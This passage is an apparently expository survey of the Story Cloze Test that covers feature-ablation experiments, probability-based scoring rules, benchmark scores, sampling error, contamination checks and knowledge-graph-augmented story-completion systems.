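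The researchers worked with 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs, philosophy and legal texts. Language models rated each passage from 1 to 5 on three qualities: whether it centres on a few characters, whether it has a clear sequence of events, and whether a reader can imagine its world. The average of the three ratings is the passage's narrativity. The method then had four steps:

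1. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, x, for every word or part of a word. A separate program called a sparse autoencoder approximates x as a sum of learned patterns, or features: x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. Most of the z values are zero at any moment.
2. For each passage, average the activity of every feature. Keep the features whose activity has a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. This left 2,529 features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of the total in each.
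3. Switch these features off by subtracting their contributions (each z times its d) from x.
4. For comparison, switch off the same number of features chosen at random, and average the results of ten such draws.

On 394 held-out passages, switching off the selected features made the next word harder for the models to predict, and the effect was larger in passages with higher narrativity. The correlation between narrativity and this effect was 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama. Switching off random features gave correlations close to zero.

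The effect is also visible in the models' writing. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the normal Llama described swerving to avoid a car, hitting a pothole and falling off. Without the features most closely tied to characters, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to give instructions.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on several benchmarks. XStoryCloze is a multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test, and CosmosQA contains questions about unstated causes and effects in personal blogs. OpenBookQA, a school science quiz, served as a control. The table gives each model's normal accuracy and the effect, in percentage points, of switching off the story features compared with switching off random features.

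| Test | Gemma-2-2B, normal | Effect | Llama-3.1-8B, normal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | 82.7% | −9.1 | 85.0% | −6.4 |
| XStoryCloze, Russian | 74.7% | −7.6 | 76.2% | −0.7 |
| XStoryCloze, Chinese | 73.3% | −5.0 | 76.4% | +0.2 |
| XStoryCloze, Hindi | 63.7% | −5.3 | 68.0% | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA | 42.6% | −2.8 | 81.2% | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 69.4% | +2.6 | 86.9% | −0.3 |

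The drops in English are much larger than their margins of error of about two points. On the science quiz, neither model did clearly worse than with random features switched off (Llama's extra loss of 0.3 points is within the margin of error). This suggests that the drop in story completion wasn't just general damage, and that at least some of what these models use to choose an ending is specific to stories.

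These results don't show that the models were tracking events. Without the story features, Gemma still scored about 71% in English and Llama about 78%. According to the automatic descriptions of the features, one Gemma feature responds to "significant chronological or sequential events", but others seem to respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences.

ROCStories also supplied 976 of the passages used to find the features. Almost all of them were rated high in narrativity, and among them the features' activity was only weakly related to the ratings. The features seem to distinguish stories from other kinds of text better than they distinguish one everyday story from another. Switching them off may therefore have made the models worse at predicting this style of prose, whether or not it affected how well they tracked the events.

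The scoring methods make this more likely. In XStoryCloze, a model's answer is the ending to whose words it assigns a higher probability, so anything that disturbs its prediction of story text can change the answer. In CosmosQA and OpenBookQA, the model picks a letter. Scores on CosmosQA fell much less, even though it is also about narratives. Part of the large drop in story completion could therefore come from the scoring method.

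Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the random features matched the story features in number but not in strength or distribution across layers. Features selected for being active in stories probably contribute more to a model's processing of a story than features picked at random, many of which may hardly be active. A fairer control would switch off features that are just as active in stories but unrelated to narrativity.

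In Gemma, switching off features found mostly with English passages also had an effect in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but in Llama it had no clear effect outside English. Llama may not need these features to follow events, or it may use different ones for stories in other languages.

Liu and colleagues themselves warn about circular reasoning. If switching off story features lowers a model's score on a story test, we can conclude that the model uses those features to make sense of events only by assuming that the test measures how well it makes sense of events. That assumption is in doubt for the Story Cloze Test, and a lower score can't confirm it.

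A more direct experiment would switch off only the features tied to the sequence of events. Liu and colleagues did this while the models were writing stories, but not on the benchmarks. Even in the writing task, the groups of features overlapped. In Llama, switching off the character features lowered the rating for event sequence by 2.02 points, more than the 1.59 points lost when the event-sequence features were switched off.

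## How language models are scored and how well they do

The fourth premise is that a model has not seen the test items before or learned patterns peculiar to them. Fine-tuning on the validation set undermines the second part, because the model learns how workers write wrong endings. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing large language models without fine-tuning. But there are several ways to turn a model's probabilities into a choice of ending, and the same model's score can vary by many points depending on the method.

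### Ways of getting an answer

A fine-tuned classifier gives each ending a score. Cui and colleagues convert the two scores, s₁ and s₂, into a probability:

P(ending 1 is right) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

Training on labelled items raises the network's scores for right endings and lowers its scores for wrong ones. The network can use any difference between them, including that wrong endings more often contain the word "hates".

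A language model needs no labelled items, because it can already give a probability to any text. It multiplies the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms instead. The result is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. There are three common rules for choosing between endings:

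- **Plain probability:** take the ending with the higher log p(ending given story).
- **Length-averaged probability:** divide that figure by the number of tokens in the ending, then take the higher result.
- **Probability ratio:** take the ending with the higher p(ending given story) / p(ending).

The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between a story and its ending, a measure that Chambers and Jurafsky used for pairs of events.

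Researchers can also put both endings in a prompt, label them A and B, and ask the model to choose a letter. The model can then compare the endings directly, whereas the three probability rules score each one separately. But its answer may depend on which ending comes first, so a careful tester runs every item in both orders. Small models may also fail to follow the instruction, even if they would give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

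### One item, three rules

Karen's story shows how the rules can disagree. She goes to a concert with her new roommate, and the show is exhilarating. The log-probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

| | Karen became good friends with her roommate. | Karen hated her roommate. |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 7 | 4 |
| Log-probability given the story | −15.4 | **−10.0** |
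| The same, divided by length | **−2.2** | −2.5 |
| Log-probability without the story | −21.0 | −11.0 |
| Log of the ratio (second row minus fourth) | **5.6** | 1.0 |

By plain probability, the model picks the wrong, hostile ending, which it rates about 220 times as probable as the right, friendly one. This is mostly because the hostile ending is shorter, and every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Averaging over length removes this advantage, and the friendly ending wins narrowly. It wins more clearly when each ending is scored by the ratio of its probability with the story to its probability without it, which is about 270 for the friendly ending and less than three for the hostile one.

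Averaging log-probability over the words doesn't help when the wrong ending is a stock phrase. In the story about Jim's debt, suppose a model gives "Jim decided to open another credit card" (seven words) a log-probability of −14 and "Jim decided to devise a plan for repayment" (eight words) −20. The first ending is wrong but has both the higher total and the higher average per word. If the log-probabilities without the story are −19 and −30, the story raises the first by 5 and the second by 10, so the ratio of the probabilities with and without the story is higher for the repayment plan.

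The ratio rises when an ending repeats unusual words from the story, because the context makes those words much more likely, whatever the ending says about them. This weakness could raise the score of a wrong ending that keeps the story's vocabulary but reverses its meaning.

### How much the rule matters

Schwartz and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a type of language model that reads one word at a time, on ROCStories and scored it in two ways. It chose the right ending 55% of the time when scored by plain probability and 67.7% of the time when scored by the ratio. The same network answered about 240 more of the 1,871 questions correctly under the ratio.

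In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They tested four sizes of the model, measured in parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. To estimate the probability "without the story", they replaced the story with a short generic phrase, because language models are poor at estimating the probability of text with nothing before it.

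| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Ending without the story | Plain | Length-averaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 50.9% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.4% | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| 13 billion | 52.0% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| 175 billion | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored by the ratio did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model scored by plain probability. A reader who compares two papers without checking their scoring rules could therefore mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between models.

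Holtzman and colleagues explain the ratio's advantage with what they call surface form competition. A model divides its probability among the different ways of wording the same idea, so a correct answer in unusual words can score lower than a worse one in common words. In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". Much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't among the options. Dividing by the answer's general probability corrects for unusual wording.

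The explanation is plausible, but their direct test of it gives only mixed support. They rearranged questions from COPA, the earlier test of causes and effects, so that the two alternatives came first and the model scored the same sentence after each. Differently worded answers could no longer compete for probability, so scoring by plain probability should have become more accurate. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.0% for one GPT-2 model but fell from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3 model. It changed by at most one point for the three smaller GPT-3 models. The rearranged questions may read less naturally, which could hide part of the effect.

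No rule is best on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 scored 77.2% with length averaging and 53.5% with the ratio. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag's wrong endings are often strange in themselves, and the ratio removes that clue. Researchers who try all the rules on the test set and report the best result will overstate the model's accuracy, so they should choose a rule in advance or on separate items.

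### The scores since 2018

Before pretrained language models, the best systems reached about 78%. Cui and colleagues' network scored 77.8% without BERT and 84.3% when it also received BERT's representation of the text, with BERT left unchanged. Fine-tuning a pretrained model worked better. With fine-tuning, OpenAI's first GPT reached 86.5% in 2018, and BERT reached 89.2% in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

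GPT-3 then came close to these scores without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with and without solved examples in the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. It scored 83.2% with no examples (zero-shot), 84.7% with one and 87.7% with 70 (few-shot). They compared endings by length-averaged probability, and Holtzman and colleagues got 83.1% zero-shot with the same rule.

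| Year | System | Preparation for the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT | Fine-tuned | 86.5% |
| 2019 | BERT | Fine-tuned | 89.2% |
| 2019 | Best BERT-based system | Fine-tuned | 91.8% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 83.2% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 70 examples in the prompt | 87.7% |
| 2021 | GLaM | None | 82.5% |
| 2021 | GLaM | 16 examples in the prompt | 86.7% |
| 2021 | FLAN | Fine-tuned on other tasks | 92.1% |

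GLaM, a Google model described in *GLaM* (2021), has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. It scored slightly lower than GPT-3 on the Story Cloze Test. Google's FLAN, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), was fine-tuned on many other tasks phrased as written instructions. Although FLAN was not trained on the test, it scored higher than the fine-tuned BERT systems. That is more impressive than a fine-tuned model's 92%, though FLAN could still be using shortcuts learned from its other tasks, such as avoiding answers with negative words if those are often wrong there too.

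The best entry on the organisers' leaderboard in November 2025 scored 93.4%, only 1.3 percentage points above the 92.1% that FLAN scored four years earlier. Leading laboratories appear to have stopped reporting the test for their flagship models, and the papers from 2026 discussed below use it for small models, speech models and models still in training. The best current systems might score higher, so these results are weak evidence of their ability.

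### Sampling error and the ceiling

Even if every item is sound, a score from a limited number of items is uncertain. For accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 85% accuracy on 1,871 items, it is 0.83 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.6 points either way. GLaM's zero-shot score is 0.7 points below GPT-3's, too small a difference to show that GPT-3 is better.

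Near the top, at 93.4%, the interval shrinks to about 1.1 points either way. FLAN and the leaderboard's best system still can't be ranked with confidence from their totals alone, since the 1.3-point gap between them is about 24 questions. Comparing their answers question by question would be more informative, because the difference between two models' scores varies less by chance when they miss mostly the same questions.

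A perfect reader might also score below 100%. Suppose that a share w of the items have the wrong answer marked as right, and that on another share a, both endings are equally good. A perfect reader fails all of the first group and, by guessing, half of the second. The ceiling is then

1 − w − a/2

If 1% of the items were mislabelled and 4% were ambiguous, the highest expected score would be 97%, because a model would get about half of the ambiguous items right by guessing. The reported human score of 100% doesn't rule out such flaws, since the filtering of items guaranteed that score. The answer to Jim's item, for example, is debatable.

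A system that scores 93.4% misses about 123 questions. If many of those questions are flawed, the test can distinguish almost no further improvement among good systems. Researchers could check by collecting the questions that strong models from different developers all miss and having new readers answer them without seeing the official labels. This would give an estimate of the highest score possible without reproducing labeling errors. A model that scored well above it would have learned those errors or already seen the labels.

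### What zero-shot testing removes

A zero-shot model can't have learned the workers' habits from labelled endings, but it could still benefit if right endings were more probable sentences regardless of the story. Holtzman and colleagues' results include scores for endings without the story, which measure this directly. The largest GPT-3 scored 51.9%, about one and a half standard deviations above guessing, and the smaller versions did no better. By contrast, Cui and colleagues' strongest system, a fine-tuned BERT with an added component, scored 80.6% from the endings alone.

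Models seem to need examples to learn the clues in the Story Cloze Test. The general probability of a sentence hardly reveals them. On HellaSwag, where a machine wrote the wrong endings, GPT-3 scored 43.5% without being given the opening, compared with 25% for guessing.

GPT-3 also gained far more from the story than the BERT-based system did. With endings scored by plain probability, adding the story raised GPT-3's accuracy by 27.4 points, or about 510 questions, while the BERT-based system gained 9.5 points, from 80.6% to 90.1%. The BERT-based system had less room to improve because it could already answer most items from the endings alone. But GPT-3's gain also grew with model size, from 15 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy without the story stayed near 50%, so the larger models did better because they made more use of the story.

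This is the best evidence so far that a good score can come from reading the story, but it has two limits. First, Holtzman and colleagues report only plain probability for endings scored without the story, and a length-averaged score might pick up clues that plain probability misses. Second, a zero-shot model can still use the story superficially, by matching its mood or predicting that a character's efforts will succeed. Models learn these habits from ordinary text, so skipping fine-tuning doesn't remove them.

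Few-shot scores fall somewhere in between. Brown and colleagues took their examples from the validation set but included only the right ending to each story, so GPT-3 couldn't learn from the prompt how workers write wrong endings. It could still learn the format and the style of right endings. Schwartz and colleagues had shown that this style differs from the way people end their own stories. Learning either the format or the style could explain part of the 4.5 points that 70 examples added.

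### Have models seen the answers?

Contamination would affect both zero-shot and fine-tuned models. The simplest check is to search the training data for passages from the test. Brown and colleagues marked a Story Cloze item as overlapping if any 13-word sequence in it also appeared in GPT-3's training data. Only two of the 1,871 items did. Removing them changed accuracy from 87.7% to 87.6%.

The FLAN paper used a similar method and found overlaps in seven items; accuracy on the rest was unchanged at 92.1%. The project page and several papers print a few test items, which may explain an overlap this small.

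In GLaM's table, by contrast, all 1,871 items overlap with the training data. The GLaM paper doesn't explain this, although it used the same method as the FLAN paper and describes its overlaps as roughly in line with earlier work. The training data may have contained a full copy of the test, or there may be an error in the matching or the table. If every item was in the training data, GLaM gained no obvious advantage from it, since it scored slightly below GPT-3.

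Searching training data for exact sequences misses paraphrases and translations of test items. It also misses a model that may have learned how ROCStories end by reading thousands of them during pretraining, even if none were test items. Whether that counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to show. This exposure doesn't reveal any answers, but it makes a good score weaker evidence of knowledge about the world.

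### A contamination test on the translated items

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, used a test that needs only the model's probabilities. They applied it to seven benchmarks, including XStoryCloze, the multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test. It works as follows:

1. Join many test items in the order in which the public file lists them, and compute the log-probability of the whole text.
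2. Shuffle the items and compute it again, many times over.
3. Check whether the published order is more probable than the shuffled ones by more than chance would explain.

If the items are in no particular order, a model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Ahuja and colleagues split 5,000 items into 48 groups and shuffled each group 768 times.

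All seven models showed the preference on XStoryCloze. They were Aya-23-8B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Earlier versions of three of them had not shown it in the same kind of test in *MEGAVERSE* (2023). This suggests that the items entered the training data of newer models, though the test can't show how many.

The method flagged 45 of the 49 combinations of model and benchmark, which is one reason for caution. If a file groups similar items together, a model may predict the published order more easily even if it was never trained on the file. Such grouping alone wouldn't explain why the older models showed no preference on XStoryCloze, unless the newer ones are better at using such patterns.

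Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, combine these results and count seven of the ten models as contaminated. They also show how much results differ between detection methods. On FLORES, a translation benchmark, earlier studies had flagged all seven models tested. A newer method, which checks whether a model handles the original items better than paraphrases, flagged 1.2% of model-language combinations. Uppadhyay and colleagues didn't run this method on XStoryCloze.

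How much could contamination raise a score? If a model would honestly get a share h of the items right, and has memorised the answers to a share m, it will score

m + (1 − m) × h

Llama-3.1-8B scores 85.0% on the English items of XStoryCloze, while a conventional 8-billion-parameter model in the GLaM paper scored 79.5% on the original Story Cloze Test. Memorisation could explain the whole gap only if Llama had memorised about 27% of the answers, which seems like a lot. Newer models also learn from more and better text, so memorisation probably explains only part of the gap, if any.

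How much a model gains from training on the test items also depends on the scoring method. A file of test items normally contains both endings and the number of the right one. Training on it would make both endings more probable, which doesn't help much when the model chooses by probability. It could help more with a prompted choice, where the model might recall the number. The order test can't show whether either happened.

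A better check would compare a model's scores on the old items with its scores on new ones written after its training ended. With 500 new items and an accuracy of 85%, the new score would be uncertain by about three points either way, so the comparison could detect a large effect but not a small one. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 87% gave no contamination analysis.

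### Where the test is still useful

The test separates small models better than large ones. Among the conventional models in the GLaM paper, zero-shot accuracy rose from 63.3% at 0.1 billion parameters to 75.1% at 1.7 billion, a gain of nearly 12 points from a 17-fold increase in size. A further 80-fold increase, to 137 billion, added only 6 points. Researchers comparing small models can therefore expect differences larger than the sampling error.

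XStoryCloze is also useful for comparing languages. It has the same 1,511 evaluation items in each language, so a gap between languages can't come from one having harder stories. Liu and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B scored 19 points lower in Hindi than in English, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 17 points lower. Both gaps are many times the sampling error of about two points.

Such a gap may arise because the model knows less Hindi or because the translation is awkward. Culture may also play a part, since the stories come from English-speaking writers and a scene such as a marriage proposal at a Ferris wheel is more familiar in some places than others. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that translated benchmarks carry over English-centred assumptions. They also cite evidence that contamination with the English version of a dataset can raise scores on its translations, which makes a good score in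 another language harder to interpret.

Researchers also use XStoryCloze to track how a model changes during pretraining. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) compares models after 100 billion and 120 billion tokens, on English and Swahili versions of the same stories. Each model gets five examples and chooses an ending by plain probability. The paper separately reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

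Counting the answers a model corrects and the answers it newly gets wrong is more informative than the change in accuracy. If a model corrects 100 answers and newly gets 80 wrong, the net gain is 20 questions, or 1.3 points, with a standard error of about √(100 + 80) = 13 questions, so the gain could easily be chance. If it corrects 25 and newly gets 5 wrong, the net gain is the same, but the standard error is only about 5 questions and the improvement is probably real.

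Speech models, which learn from recorded speech without any text, do less well. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) say in *GSLM2* that such models can need up to 10,000 times as much training data as text models for similar results. Researchers test them on spoken recordings of the 1,871 items. The model assigns a probability to the sounds of each ending and chooses the more probable one. Random guessing scores 50%.

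The Story Cloze Test has two spoken versions. Spoken StoryCloze keeps the original wrong endings, while Topic StoryCloze replaces them with endings from other stories. The second is much easier, because a model can reject most random endings by the change of subject alone. It would be a poor test of common sense for a text model, but it tests whether a speech model has learned anything about meaning from sound alone.

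Higuchi and colleagues trained models with up to 6.5 billion parameters on as much as 6 million hours of speech. They report that their method narrows the gap with text models by about a factor of 100 on Topic StoryCloze and on tests of vocabulary and grammar. Topic StoryCloze is the easier version of StoryCloze, so the result shows progress in following a topic but doesn't show how well the models follow events.

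Some researchers now use only the contexts and discard both endings. For *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), language models wrote 32-token continuations of 200 stories from the validation set. Claude then compared pairs of continuations, shown in random order, on coherence and language quality. This avoids the clues in the workers' endings, but the result depends on Claude's judgement. With 200 stories, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

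## Adding scenes and structured common-sense knowledge

Between 2017 and 2020, several teams tried to give programs the common-sense knowledge that readers bring to a story, such as which events follow from which and what the characters want. Their systems scored higher than earlier ones. If the added knowledge raised the scores, that would be evidence that the Story Cloze Test requires it. But the teams were also adopting better language models, and almost any added component can raise scores a little.

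### Events, mood and topic

Chaturvedi, Peng and Roth (2017), in *Story Comprehension for Predicting What Happens Next*, assumed that a wrong ending spoils a story through its events, its mood or its topic. In one of their items, Wesley is happy to see his aunt, gets jealous when she pays attention to his little sister, and bites her hand. In the right ending he is scolded, and in the wrong one his aunt gives him a cookie for being so nice. Their coherence model scores each ending on all three aspects:

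- **Events:** Software reduces each sentence to its verbs and linking words, so the bite becomes "Get.01-and-bit.01" and the two endings become "scold.01" and "give.01". A language model trained on ROCStories and 20 years of the *New York Times* estimates how probable each ending's event is after the earlier ones.
- **Mood:** The program labels the beginning, middle and fourth sentence of the context positive, negative or neutral by counting emotional words. It has learned from ROCStories which mood usually comes next.
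- **Topic:** For each noun and verb in the ending, the program finds the most similar one in the context, then averages the similarities.

In the corpus, 74% of happy stories end happily, but only 52% of sad stories end sadly. When a story starts badly and then improves, the chance of a happy ending is about 70%. A program can use these tendencies without tracking what happens to the characters.

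Different items call for different clues, so the model includes a hidden variable, z, for the aspect that matters most:

P(answer) = Σ P(z) × P(answer given z)

The sum runs over the three aspects, and P(z) depends on how much the two endings differ in each. For example, Maria makes candy apples in one story, but in the wrong ending her apple pie is delicious. The model gave topic a weight of 40% for this story, well above its usual share.

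This weighting raised accuracy to 77.6%, from 74.4% for a logistic regression that used the same features without the weighting. The regression scored 71.6% using events alone, 64.5% using mood alone and 55.2% using topic alone.

The event scores could reflect some of the clues that let other classifiers reach 72.4% from the endings alone, so the result for events is weaker evidence than it seems that the test depends on knowing which events follow from others. The scores use the probability of an ending's event without dividing by how common that event is in general, so they partly reflect which events workers chose for wrong endings. The model's fall to 60.8% on version 1.5 fits this explanation.

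Liu, Cohn and Baldwin (2018), in *Narrative Modeling with Memory Chains and Semantic Supervision*, also found little benefit from marking events. They gave a neural network a separate memory for each aspect, plus a spare one, and trained it with labels showing which words should change which memory. It averaged 78.5% over five runs. Without the mood labels the average dropped to 75.9%, but without the event labels it was 78.7%. They blame frequent errors by the software that labelled the events.

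### ConceptNet as word similarity

The coherence model learned almost everything from text. Chen, Chen and Yu (2018), in *Incorporating Structured Commonsense Knowledge in Story Completion*, added ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores facts as labelled links between words, such as (dog, HasA, tail). The version in *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) has over 21 million links of 36 main kinds, including UsedFor and Causes. In *Story Ending Generation with Incremental Encoding and Commonsense Knowledge*, Guan, Wang and Huang (2018) used ConceptNet to write endings.

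Chen and colleagues' system doesn't look up these links when it reads a story. It uses Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that Speer and colleagues adjusted to fit ConceptNet. Their method starts with vectors learned from text, q̂, and finds new vectors, q, that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ [ αᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|² ]

The α term keeps each word near its original position, and the β term pulls it towards the words it is linked to. In Numberbatch, "diet" and "overweight" have a cosine similarity of 0.453, compared with 0.326 in GloVe, a set of vectors learned from text alone.

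The adjustment loses the labels on the links, so the vectors encode that diets are related to being overweight, but not that being overweight is a reason to go on a diet.

### Agatha's finches

In one story from Chen and colleagues, Agatha has always wanted pet birds and buys two finches. She soon can't stand their noise, and their mess is even worse. She returns them in the right ending and buys two more in the wrong one. The system judges the endings in four steps:

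1. OpenAI's first GPT model, fine-tuned on the task, reads the whole story with each ending. Its final internal list of numbers, h, gives a probability P_N = softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and softmax is the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities.
2. VADER rates the mood of each sentence. A recurrent network trained on ROCStories predicts the ending's mood, m, from the context, and the system compares this with the mood of the actual ending, e: P_S = softmax(m W e), with its own learned W.
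3. For each context sentence j, the program takes every content word w in the ending and finds the most similar word u in that sentence, skipping words with the same stem. It then averages over the n words of the ending: dⱼ = (1/n) Σ max cos(w, u). The four averages give a probability, P_C.
4. A gate, which is a small learned layer, gives the three parts weights that add up to 1. The system chooses the ending with the higher weighted sum, g_N P_N + g_S P_S + g_C P_C.

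For Agatha's story, Chen and colleagues report these values, except that the 0.50 for mood is an assumption based on their remark that both endings are neutral:

| Part | Weight | Probability of the right ending |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative (GPT) | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Mood | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Knowledge (Numberbatch) | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The weighted sum is about 0.67 for returning the birds and 0.33 for buying more. The GPT component determined this result, since the knowledge component favored the wrong ending. Chen and colleagues explain that "buy" is closer to "want" and "purchase" than "return" is. Someone reading about Agatha would instead use the knowledge that people get rid of things that annoy them.

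In another story, the knowledge part leads the program to the right answer, but for a questionable reason. The narrator finds a stray dog with a collar and calls its owners, who come to the park to pick it up. They thank the narrator for finding their dog in the right ending and let the narrator keep it in the wrong one. GPT scored the wrong ending slightly higher. The knowledge part scored the right one higher because "stray" and "collar" are close to "dog" and "find", and only the right ending contains the word "dog". A reader would instead reject the wrong ending because owners who come to collect a dog presumably want it back.

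### What the ConceptNet vectors added

Chen and colleagues tested the system with different parts removed:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT alone, OpenAI's published score | 86.5% |
| GPT alone, in Chen and colleagues' system | 85.3% |
| GPT and mood | 85.6% |
| GPT and knowledge | 87.2% |
| All three | 87.6% |
| Mood and knowledge, without GPT | 65.9% |
| All three, but GPT reads the context and ending separately | 78.4% |

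Adding the knowledge part raises accuracy by about two points (about 37 questions), whether or not the system also uses mood. But the full system scores only 1.1 points (about 21 questions) higher than OpenAI's published result for GPT. Two teams got scores 1.2 points apart with the same pretrained model, possibly because Chen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the labelled stories for tuning.

A score of 87.6% has a standard error of 0.76 points. Chen and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant, but such a test only accounts for variation due to the choice of questions, not variation between training runs, and they give only one score per version. In Liu, Cohn and Baldwin's experiments with a different network, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points. A two-point gain is probably real, but a 1.1-point gain is harder to trust.

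Having GPT process the context and ending separately lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, more than four times the drop from removing the knowledge component.

The gain may not come from ConceptNet, either. Numberbatch also contains information from ordinary word vectors trained on text, and Chen and colleagues don't report results with GloVe in its place. When Speer and colleagues chose the ending whose average vector was closest to the story's, Numberbatch scored 59.4%, no better than several sets of vectors built without ConceptNet. They warned against calling this "story understanding", since it only requires that a story not change the subject.

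There is some evidence that ConceptNet helps. Chaturvedi and colleagues' topic measure, a similar calculation with GloVe, scored 55.2% by itself, compared with 63.8% for Chen and colleagues' knowledge part. However, Chen and colleagues' measure also keeps a separate number for each context sentence and ignores repeated words, so ConceptNet may not be the reason for its higher score.

Both systems failed on a story that requires social knowledge. Anita turns down Johnny's invitation because she doesn't feel well. That night he goes to a club and sees her dancing with another man. The right ending is that he didn't ask her out again, and the wrong ending is that he did, or wanted to. A reader has to realise that Anita lied and infer that she probably isn't interested in Johnny. Word similarity doesn't help because the endings share most of their words, and the right ending contains "not", which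 usually marks a wrong ending in this test.

### Rebuilding the scene

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Scene Restoring for Narrative Machine Reading Comprehension*, argued that ConceptNet helps a program understand the things a story mentions but not its events. If a man's face is covered in blood, a program can't tell from facts about faces and blood that he is hurt and needs medical help. They wanted a program to fill in the scene as readers do, including people's reasons and the effects of their actions.

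For this, Tian and colleagues used ATOMIC, a knowledge graph about events. About 877,000 links connect 24,313 events, such as "PersonX repels PersonY's attack", to likely causes, effects and traits. No such graph covers every sentence in a story, so they used COMET, a GPT model fine-tuned on ATOMIC. Given an event and a type of link, COMET writes what belongs at the other end.

The story about Gina's pencils, which ends with her yelling at Dave's desk, illustrates the method. The inferences in step 2 are invented to show the format.

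1. Replace the people with placeholders: "PersonX marched to PersonY's desk and began yelling."
2. Ask COMET why X did this, how it affects X and Y, and how people would describe X. Then put the names back: "Gina wanted her pencils back", "Gina gets a sore throat", "Dave gets scared", "Gina is angry".
3. Build a graph with seven nodes: the event, the two people and the four inferences. Link the event to everything else, and each inference to the person it concerns.
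4. Do the same for the other sentences, leaving out any person the sentence doesn't mention. Link each event to the next and each person to their other appearances in the story.
5. Have BERT read the context together with one candidate ending, and use its output as the starting numbers for the events and people. BERT encodes the inferences separately.
6. Update the numbers along the links, combine them into a score for the ending, and repeat for the other ending.

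The ending is not a separate event in the graph. It affects the calculation through BERT, which reads it alongside the context.

The updates use a network that Tian and colleagues call the Graph Dimensional-Iteration Network, or GDIN. It builds on a standard graph network whose basic step is

H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W )

H contains the current numbers for every node, and H′ contains the new ones. A records which nodes are linked, I links each node to itself, and D counts each node's links. W is learned during training, and σ is a fixed function that lets the network learn more than simple sums.

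Each node in a network of this kind receives a weighted mixture of its own numbers and its neighbours'. The weight between nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of links, including the one to itself. "Gina is angry" has three links (to the event, to Gina and to itself), while Gina has five, so the weight between them is 1/√15, or about 0.26.

GDIN alternates between links within a sentence and links between sentences. Gina's anger first changes her node in the fourth sentence, then her nodes in earlier sentences, and then the events in those earlier sentences. The network then takes a weighted average of the events and joins it to BERT's summary of the text. Learned weights turn the result into a score for each ending, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities.

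The graph now contains a statement that makes "Gina was very angry" an easy choice over "Gina was very calm". But the word "yelling" is also in BERT's input, and BERT's summary goes directly into the final score, so the model could choose correctly without the graph.

### Separating knowledge from structure

Tian and colleagues' system scored 91.9%, which is 2.7 points, or about 51 questions, more than BERT alone. These are the versions they tested, with a system by Cui and colleagues that uses no knowledge base:

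| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 89.2% |
| BERT with Cui and colleagues' comparison of endings | 90.1% |
| BERT with COMET's inferences added as ordinary text | 90.2% |
| BERT with all the links in a single graph | 90.9% |
| BERT with GDIN, one pass | 90.8% |
| BERT with GDIN, two passes | 91.9% |
| BERT with GDIN, three passes | 91.4% |
| BERT with GDIN, four passes | 91.0% |
| BERT with GDIN, five passes | 90.9% |

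Giving BERT the inferences as text raises its score by only one point. Cui and colleagues gained almost as much by comparing the two endings, without any outside knowledge. The two systems' scores differ by about two questions.

Putting the same inferences into GDIN adds another 1.7 points, or about 32 questions. Tian and colleagues conclude that a graph describes the scene in a form the program can use better. That is possible, but the graph also records the order of events and who is who. They didn't test the graph without COMET's inferences, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on common-sense knowledge.

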